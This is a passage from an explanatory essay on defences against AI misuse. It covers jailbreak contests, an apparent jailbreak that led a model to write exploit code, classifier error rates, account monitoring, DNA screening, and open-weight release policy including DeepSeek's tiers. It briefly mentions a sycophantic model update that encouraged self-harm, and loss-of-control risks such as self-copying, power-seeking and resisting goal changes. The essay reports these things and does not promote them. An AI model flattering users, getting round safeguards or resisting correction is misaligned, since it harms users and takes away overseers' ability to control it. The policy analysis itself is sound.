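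Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of trying, but that is limited evidence that none exists. Nobody won the contest for the system in the third row either, and experts working outside the contest later broke that system with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's classifiers in more than 1,000 hours of a similar contest, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can catch the people looking for them.

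### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones, about the share of jailbreaks that Anthropic's first system stopped, and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, the refusal rate of the latest system. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 84% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The general formula is:

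```
harmless share of blocked requests  =  f(1 − p) / ( f(1 − p) + d·p )
```

In this formula, p is the share of all requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The figure of 100 harmful requests is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocked requests |
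|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 34% |

Better detection hardly changes this. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests in the original example, 83% of the blocked requests would still be harmless. The false-alarm rate matters much more. At the older rate of 0.38%, the harmless share would be 98%.

The classifier in this example is still useful, since it stops nearly all the harmful requests and blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. But a single block is weak evidence about the person who sent the request. A provider that closed accounts after one block would mostly close innocent people's accounts. Passing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, is a more proportionate response.

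Providers also cause some false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company's classifiers block anyway. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The system that refused 0.05% of requests covered only weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry. This suggests that the low refusal rate depends on guarding a narrow set of subjects, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

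### Judging an account over many requests

A provider can judge an account much more reliably than a single request, because one account rarely gets several false alarms by chance. Suppose a service has a million accounts that each send 100 requests, and 100 of those accounts each send 20 harmful ones. The classifier is much worse than before and catches only half of the harmful requests, but its false-alarm rate is still 0.05%. Staff review every account with three or more flags.

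Nearly all of the 100 attackers will reach three flags. A harmless user has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so, which adds about 20 accounts. Of the 120 or so accounts under review, only about 16% are harmless, even though the classifier misses half of what it should catch.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but they aren't. A virologist whose work triggers the classifier today will probably trigger it again tomorrow. The real list would therefore contain many more legitimate researchers, and a reviewer would have to look at what they were asking or find out who they are.

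A provider can also use an account's history to detect a plan spread over many innocent-looking requests, or a search for a jailbreak. In the tests of Anthropic's latest system, attackers made 198,000 attempts and had one serious success, which took 30 hours to find. On a real service, most of those attempts would leave a trace before the attacker got anything useful. An attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, but then has to obtain them.

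This kind of monitoring requires the provider to keep people's conversations for a while. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic, including traffic from businesses, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. Business customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says gives customers as much privacy as if it stored nothing. Without that system, a hospital or law firm that can't accept 30 days of storage might have chosen a model it could run itself, with no monitoring.

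### Identity checks and graded access

If a provider knows that a user is a virologist at a laboratory with good security, it can relax safeguards that would hinder the user's work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of the company's services after reviewing, among other things, their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

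Providers can vary access by subject as well as by person. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 that removed the biology safeguards but kept the hacking safeguards. For its newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one verification programme for life scientists and another for security teams. These programmes let a provider use strict classifiers on the public service while still giving the restricted abilities to verified users who need them.

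Vetting people takes time, however, and most researchers are still waiting for access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company has enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme for its strongest models, but other researchers in biology and chemistry are limited to weaker models for now. Vetting also can't rule out a malicious employee at a trusted institution, so a provider has reason to keep monitoring vetted accounts.

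An identity check makes it harder for ordinary users to return under a new name after a ban, but it also reduces their privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, the company can store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video of the user, and facial measurements.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it, with immediate effect, to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

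### Correcting or withdrawing a model

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Their technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine programming. Still, the repair reached every user within three weeks of the first complaint, which strongly supports keeping safeguards in the service.

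The episode is less impressive as an example of preventing harm. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, but if its tests are right, the suspension didn't stop anyone from getting this particular help. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, and the Amazon technique would presumably score low on it.

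In a simpler case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT, in April 2025. Outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with people) and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If someone discovered a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could release a corrected version and websites could stop offering the old one, but nobody could reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

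Central control can also spread mistakes. The fault in GPT-4o came from an update, and a provider can deliver a bad update to all its users as quickly as a good one. François and colleagues list protection against unexpected model updates as a benefit of open systems, because developers who control every part of their system decide when to change it. A bank that has tested one version of a model may prefer to keep an unchanged copy, even if it must install any corrections itself.

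### What the service cannot reach

The main objection to relying on the service is that its safeguards aren't part of the model's weights, so a person who runs a model at home and wants harmful answers can leave the safeguards out. Someone who stole the weights of a hosted model could do the same.

Supporters reply that the most capable models are hosted, so the service can guard the abilities that matter most. The most capable models were still hosted in December 2026, but the service can guard any particular ability only for a limited time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An ability available only through a guarded service this year may well be in a downloadable model next year, though the delay gives other people some time to prepare for it.

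Providers can try to lengthen that period by making distillation harder. In distillation, people train a new model on a stronger model's answers, and they can then release the copy without safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screen for large-scale attempts to do this and pass the requests to a weaker model. It is unclear how much this slows the spread of dangerous abilities, since developers of open-weight models also make progress on their own.

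The reply also assumes that a provider's safeguards are good enough for its own best models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has probably done as much as any company to develop such safeguards. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic could hold these models back because it had kept the weights, but the pause also means it didn't yet trust the service around them to make a general release safe.

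## The view that defences belong mainly outside AI systems

Refusal training and classifiers both depend on judging a request from the text the system receives. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the text often doesn't contain enough information to judge. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They would put the main defences where people use a model's output, such as in email systems and on social media platforms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls measures outside the model and its immediate deployment "societal safeguards", and includes physical controls and supply-chain security among them.

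Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a use is harmful usually depends on its context, such as what the person will do with the answer.
2. The model lacks that context, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
3. The model must therefore refuse many harmless requests or help with many harmful ones.
4. The main defences against misuse therefore belong at the places where attackers use the output.

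Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with requests that even a perfectly trained model would have no reason to refuse. Their argument does not depend on jailbreaks, which they think developers may be able to fix.

### Emails, pathogens and accurate news

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a specific person. Such an email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model is not given, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

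The biology example is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model could help with this work, but most of the questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so it would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a terrorist. Few safeguards of any kind could provide that certainty. A narrower restriction is also possible, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained lacked specialised knowledge of biological threats but could presumably still help with routine lab technique.

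The evidence about biology has also changed since the essay. In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that the models of the time already made such weapons more likely. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, discusses frontier models that can troubleshoot laboratory work, which Narayanan and Kapoor counted among the hard parts. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that several AI companies have added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, but it is no longer safe to assume that a model only repeats what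 a search engine would find.

The third example is disinformation. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Refusals can do very little here, because the text the model writes is accurate.

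### Deciding without the context

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so the model needs no further context to refuse. Reciting memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They at first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured agreed. They still think refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

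This concession weakens the third step. A developer who doesn't know the context of a request can still estimate how often requests of that kind lead to harm, and how bad the harm would be. Refusing is then worthwhile if:

```
p · H  >  (1 − p) · B
```

Here p is the share of such requests that are harmful, H is the average harm from answering a harmful one, and B is the average benefit of answering a harmless one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing them all makes sense only when H is more than 999 times B. The harm from an extra phishing email is probably far below that threshold. Detailed help with a pandemic virus could easily exceed it, even if nearly everyone who asks is a legitimate researcher.

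Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in his newsletter *Jural Networks* in May 2024, arguing that AI safety is sometimes a model property. He thinks the essay makes important points, but he objects to blanket statements about where safety measures belong. Some work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and choosing between them takes care. He can accept that harm depends on context that the model often lacks, but he denies that model-level measures are therefore unlikely to achieve much. A measure can be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes across all the contexts where people use the model, even if it gets many individual cases wrong.

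The two sides are closer than their titles imply, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning and testing models is useful. They disagree mainly about how many dangerous uses resemble phishing and how many resemble the pandemic virus. O'Keefe seems right about the logic, but phishing does show that a safeguard in the model is nearly useless against some important harms.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) challenges the second step instead. It argues for controlling who gets answers to dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. A provider that vets its users has some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

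They partly accept this too. They call account monitoring a notable potential safety advantage of closed models and think it is much easier than building safety into a model, though in 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well it worked. They would require anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. So they would place defences outside the model, and most but not all of them outside the AI system as well.

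### What a release adds to existing risk

If the main defences are outside the model, it may matter less whether its weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

```
marginal risk  =  expected harm with the release  −  expected harm without it
```

Both terms have to allow for defences, including those that people would add in response. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it and worked through two cases:

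| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; a Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
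| Assess existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, layer their protections and pay for reports of flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, models tuned to depict a particular person, and documented harm |
| Ask how easily defences could improve | Fairly easily, since AI also helps defenders | With difficulty, though platforms can act against specially tuned models and images |
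| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Result in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The image case shows why the starting point matters. People made such images long before AI, but open models let someone with no editing skills make convincing ones of a particular person. Closed image generators can enforce a ban on this, while users of open ones can easily get round it. Whether a model is open or closed therefore matters here, even by the standards of people who are sceptical of safeguards in models.

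Researchers can measure part of marginal risk by comparing people given a model with people given only the internet. OpenAI did this for biological threats, and Narayanan and Kapoor considered its study much better than earlier ones with no such comparison. But the study tested only whether people could find information, not whether a model could help them get a laboratory, reagents and equipment, so it could have missed the most important kind of help.

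Such comparisons remain uncommon. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and unforeseen dangers.

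### The low rating for hacking two years later

The low rating for finding software flaws depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 that assumption looked doubtful. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes an April 2026 paper in which researchers used a mid-tier open-weight model with purpose-built software to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome.

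These were researchers, not criminals, and Google can repair a flaw once somebody reports it. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders if they can keep up with the repairs. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, new models found flaws faster and in greater numbers, but repairs did not speed up to match. Open-weight models, with their supporting software, were also approaching the abilities of closed ones.

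O'Keefe had anticipated part of this problem in a second post in May 2024, where he argued that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence. This could happen if a large software company patches its products within days while a small hospital takes months. Attackers can then use the same vulnerability against the hospital, even if defenders as a whole have better tools.

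The evidence that undermines the low rating also strengthens the case for outside defences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as accepting that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from bad actors. Rescorla (2026), a security engineer, also thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. If they are right, somebody has to repair vulnerable software whether or not developers restrict their models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to restrict models may divert money and political attention from these repairs. But restrictions can also give people more time to make them, so the two don't have to conflict.

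### Filtering email and links

Narayanan and Kapoor say that email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses are the best defence against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. A scanner can check who sent the email, how many people received it and where its links lead, which is evidence the model lacked.

A typical mail service first checks the sender by looking up which servers may send mail for the domain in the address and verifying a cryptographic signature on the message. This catches forged addresses, but not lookalike domains that the attacker owns. The service then scores the message on signs such as the age of the domain and complaints from other recipients, and it may open attachments on an isolated machine to see what they do. It also compares links with lists of known harmful pages. Some services check again when the reader clicks, because an attacker can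 change a page after the email arrives. Web browsers use similar lists, so they can warn the reader even when the mail filter misses the message.

Most of these checks work equally well whether an email is written badly or perfectly. A filter that relied on spelling mistakes would be useless against a language model, but better prose doesn't affect a check for newly registered domains.

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but this figure combines crude bulk mail with the targeted messages that are hardest to catch. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every million harmful messages would arrive. If AI let attackers send ten million messages for the same cost, up to 10,000 would arrive unless the filter improved.

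Lists of harmful links also can't include a page until someone discovers it. Oest and colleagues (2020) found in *Sunrise to Sunset* that phishing attacks lasted an average of 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Security organisations detected an attack about nine hours after the first victim visited, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. These figures predate modern chatbots, and detection may be faster now, but they show why a list protects the later victims of an attack much better than the first ones.

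A better defence makes the victim's mistake harmless. A passkey, which replaces a password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, works only on the website it was created for, so someone fooled by a phishing email can't give it to a fake login page. A passkey doesn't help if the email persuades the victim to transfer money or install a program.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It may also compare the protein the DNA would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Many matches are innocent because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist reviews flagged orders. The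 company also checks the customer's identity and institution, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. It can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

Screening orders for genetic sequences fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. A model answering a question about lab technique can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist, but a supplier knows which sequence the customer wants and where to send it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, an altered local copy or a textbook. It doesn't stop someone who gets a pathogen from nature or steals one from a laboratory.

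Screening has had serious gaps. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. A cautious supplier does little good if customers can order from a less careful one.

AI has also created new problems for the screening software. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and screening tools could not reliably recognise the redesigned versions. After the team worked with the tools' developers on corrections, the tools caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work. This is encouraging, but the figure covers only known kinds of harmful protein, and suppliers still have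 to install the software and act on its warnings.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends making screening mandatory, which would address the problem of careless suppliers. Somebody would still have to pay for it, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that outside defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think AI developers, who profit from the beneficial uses, have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but they see no legal way to make them do so.

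### Agents that carry out whole tasks

The essay mostly describes models that answer one request at a time. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent running a whole phishing campaign would build the fake login page as well as write the email. The second step of the argument fails for a task like this, because the agent would have the context that the model in the original example lacked.

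Attackers can hide their purpose by giving the agent only part of the work, but they then have to plan the campaign and do the rest themselves. That takes some of the skill the agent would otherwise have replaced. Refusals by hosted agents may therefore work best against unskilled people, whom agents also help most.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to give early warning if models became able to automate a chain of attack, from gathering information on social media to taking over an account and hiding the traces. They thought the warning should lead people to strengthen defences outside the model. Agents make this more urgent because some existing protection came from the difficulty of carrying out attacks. A company that patches its software slowly, for example, may have been relying on a shortage of skilled attackers, whereas a supplier's screening doesn't depend on the customer being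 incompetent.

In biology, agents don't always have enough context to recognise harm. GovAI warns that coding agents could modify specialised biological AI models or create new ones, and that safeguards need further work to distinguish harmful from legitimate coding of this kind. It concludes that physical controls such as DNA screening may be more robust to capable coding agents than data filtering or refusals, but it still favours using all of them together. This is probably the most defensible argument for outside defences, because it doesn't assume that safeguards in the model are useless.

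The spread of agents doesn't seem to have changed Narayanan and Kapoor's general outlook. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In September 2026, they still listed *AI safety is not a model property* among their foundational essays.

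## The view that the release of weights is the decision that counts

Some people think the most important safety decision is whether to publish a model's weights, because a developer can publish them in a day and can never take them back, while defences outside AI systems improve slowly.

Casper and colleagues supply most of the facts behind this view. Once weights are public, anyone can change them or use them without oversight, and the spread of copies can't be reversed. Responsibility also becomes hard to trace. An open-weight model often passes through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries, and anyone involved can add harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that a particular input triggers. Researchers also struggle to measure how people use these models, so a developer may never find out whether releasing the weights did more good than harm.

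If a developer can't depend on anything it does after publication, the decision to publish is its last chance to act on what it has learned about how well its safeguards work. Calling that decision its last dependable control would slightly overstate the case, because data filtering and tamper-resistant training continue to protect every unaltered copy. But these measures, which Casper and colleagues devote much of their paper to improving, only make misuse harder, and the developer has to complete them before it publishes.

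A developer that waits can still publish next month, whereas one that publishes can't change its mind. Roughly, it is worth waiting k months for more testing if:

```
p · q · H  >  k · B
```

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that the extra testing would reveal this, H is the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and B is the public benefit of having the weights for a month. If p is 2%, q is 50% and the wait is one month, waiting makes sense when H is more than 100 times B. For a hosted model, H covers only the harm done before the provider withdraws it, so a provider can reasonably launch sooner. The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model during the wait.

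### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, which the company took down within a day, sets out a procedure for making this decision. 观察者网 described the 12-page document from copies other people had saved. The document is good evidence of what DeepSeek was planning, but weaker evidence of what it will do.

DeepSeek would approve the hosted service and the open weights separately, and would assess four areas of risk for each approval. Evaluators ask whether the model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and whether it makes any stage of work on a chemical or biological weapon easier, from design to use. The third area is harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or people who make very important decisions. The fourth is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵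 reports that this area includes a model copying or improving itself, seeking power, and resisting changes to its goals.

Evaluators then compare the model with two reference groups, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models available only through controlled access. They rate each area separately because, as ChinaTechNews explains, a model that trails the best models on average could still lead in one dangerous area. Each rating has its own conditions for publishing the weights:

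| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment, including a test without the service's safeguards |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | The same test; a red-line analysis; strict safety measures, preferably ones that still work after release; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
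| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the committee |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it won't accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five across the four areas, and each depends on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. Evaluators estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and state how uncertain they are. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

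The preference for measures that still work after release is probably the most useful of the L2 conditions, because it discourages DeepSeek from counting protections that a downloaded copy lacks. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西, the measures the company has in mind include cleaning the pretraining data and further training on high-quality examples, both of which affect the weights. For open releases, DeepSeek also plans to publish a model card (a document describing the model and its evaluation), set licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm, and watch for public reports of problems. These steps help careful users, but a malicious user can ignore a licence. DeepSeek has also mostly used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so it isn't clear how the company would add restrictions without changing licences.

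ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Expert judgement is defensible, since no test score reliably marks the point where a model becomes too dangerous to publish. But it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, because they would see only a summary of the evaluation results and the reasons for release in the model card.

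An ethics committee makes those judgements. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will presumably face pressure to release models. DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should help. But 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests.

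### How relative tiers can drift upwards

DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so the same ability can receive a lower rating after somebody publishes a stronger model. Suppose evaluators could measure hacking ability on a single scale, and that a model became too dangerous to publish at 65. The strongest open-weight model starts at 50, and the leading closed model stays well ahead:

| Release | Strongest open-weight model beforehand | New model | Leading closed model | Tier |
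|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 55 | 75 | L2 |
| Second | 55 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| Third | 60 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| Fourth | 65 | 70 | 90 | L2 |

Each new model is only 5 points stronger than the one before, and all four get the same rating, although the last two are too dangerous to publish. None reaches L3 because the closed models improve at the same pace. After the fourth release, a model scoring 69 would even be rated L1 and need only a standard assessment.

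The policy has two protections against this. Every L2 model needs a red-line analysis, which should cover the danger itself and not just how far the model goes beyond the last release. 智东西 also reports that evaluators must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. Both could work, but only if the committee refuses a model that is only slightly stronger than one it has approved. A fixed numerical limit would make that refusal easier.

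L1 models don't need a red-line analysis, and the open-weight reference group includes other companies' models. If a less careful developer published a model at 80, DeepSeek could treat anything below 80 as L1. This is partly reasonable, because holding back a weaker model does little good when people can already download a stronger one. But a weaker model can still add risk if it is cheaper to run or works on an ordinary laptop, because more people can then use it.

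DeepSeek could reduce the drift by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the strongest open-weight model on the day the policy took effect. Any model well above the baseline would need a red-line analysis, whatever other companies had published since. After a few years, this would require pointless reviews of unremarkable models, so the company would have to raise the baseline from time to time. It would do so deliberately and could give its reasons, whereas the threshold under the current tiers rises automatically.

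The tiers can also become stricter unintentionally. The upper reference group contains only models available through a controlled service. If leading companies keep their best models internal, that reference point will stop rising. Open-weight developers who continue to improve their models would then reach L3 sooner.

### Releasing a model in stages

DeepSeek must consider a staged release for L2 models. Casper and colleagues explain that developers who give people partial access first can watch for unexpected uses, and then change the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. A cautious developer might go through these stages:

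| Stage | What the developer can learn | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | What the model can do without safeguards, and after retraining | Yes |
| Access for selected outside experts | Dangers and weaknesses that its own staff missed | Yes |
| Hosted service | What ordinary people use the model for, and how often they try to misuse it | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers' training changes the model's abilities and refusals | Yes, if it keeps the tuned weights |
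| Open weights | What other people build, if they publish it or someone reports it | No |

A company that judges by the hosted stages will probably underestimate misuse after the weights are released. People who want help with a crime have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, and to wait for the weights if they expect the company to publish them. Six months without incident on a hosted service is good evidence about accidents and unexpected uses, but weaker evidence about determined attackers. Internal testing is more informative about attackers because testers can retrain the model themselves.

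Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with the smallest version. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions between February and November 2019. In August, before OpenAI published the largest version, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own replication of it. OpenAI could still learn from the smaller versions, but it no longer controlled when the public would get a model of the largest size.

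### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the gap as four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months. The institute tested models on individual hacking tasks and simulated computer networks, where open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed models and were much cheaper to run.

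The older estimate of 6–12 months was for general ability, so comparing it with AISI's figure doesn't show how fast the gap in hacking has narrowed. The drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is better evidence because both figures are for hacking. Even so, a model can match an older one on tests and still be less reliable in a real attack. The gap in biology could also be quite different.

The gap may also have widened for the strongest models. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, an open-weight model would have matched them between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough, because an unusually large jump might take longer to match and chip export controls could slow some developers.

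AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. After that, AISI expects open weights to create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from models with dangerous abilities. If the gap fell from eight months to five and a half, the midpoints of the two ranges, defenders would have almost a third less time to prepare.

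### How much time a developer gains by waiting

A developer that holds back its weights delays public access only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. In the simplest case:

```
months gained  =  the smaller of D and R
```

Holding back a model's weights delays public access to a model that capable only until another developer publishes a comparable one. If that takes three months, a developer that waits a year gains three months of delay, and so does one that never publishes.

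AISI's estimate gives a rough value of R for a company with one of the best closed models. It is less useful for a company like DeepSeek, whose releases have helped to set the open-weight frontier. For DeepSeek, R is its lead over other open-weight developers, which is probably shorter than the gap between open and closed models. Such a company might reasonably decide that it gains very little by waiting.

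If every company reasons this way, however, they give up time they could have gained together. Suppose four developers are each two months from publishing a model that could help with serious cyberattacks. A developer that waits alone gains only two months, but all four could gain a year by agreeing to wait that long, provided no fifth developer catches up. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, since the first company to break it might win many users.

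Some developers seem willing to accept limits if their competitors do too. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. Reducing an ability before release lets a company stay in the market, so it may be easier to sustain than withholding the model. But it depends on methods that remove knowledge durably, and hacking is one of the hardest abilities to remove without making the model worse at programming.

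The value of a few months depends on how defenders use them. A browser maker can fix a flaw and update most of its users within weeks, but a government could take years to make DNA screening mandatory. A gap of four to seven months is therefore much more valuable for popular software than for problems that need new laws. If defenders do nothing in that time, the delay still postpones the harm, but the eventual release is just as dangerous.

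### The case for publishing weights

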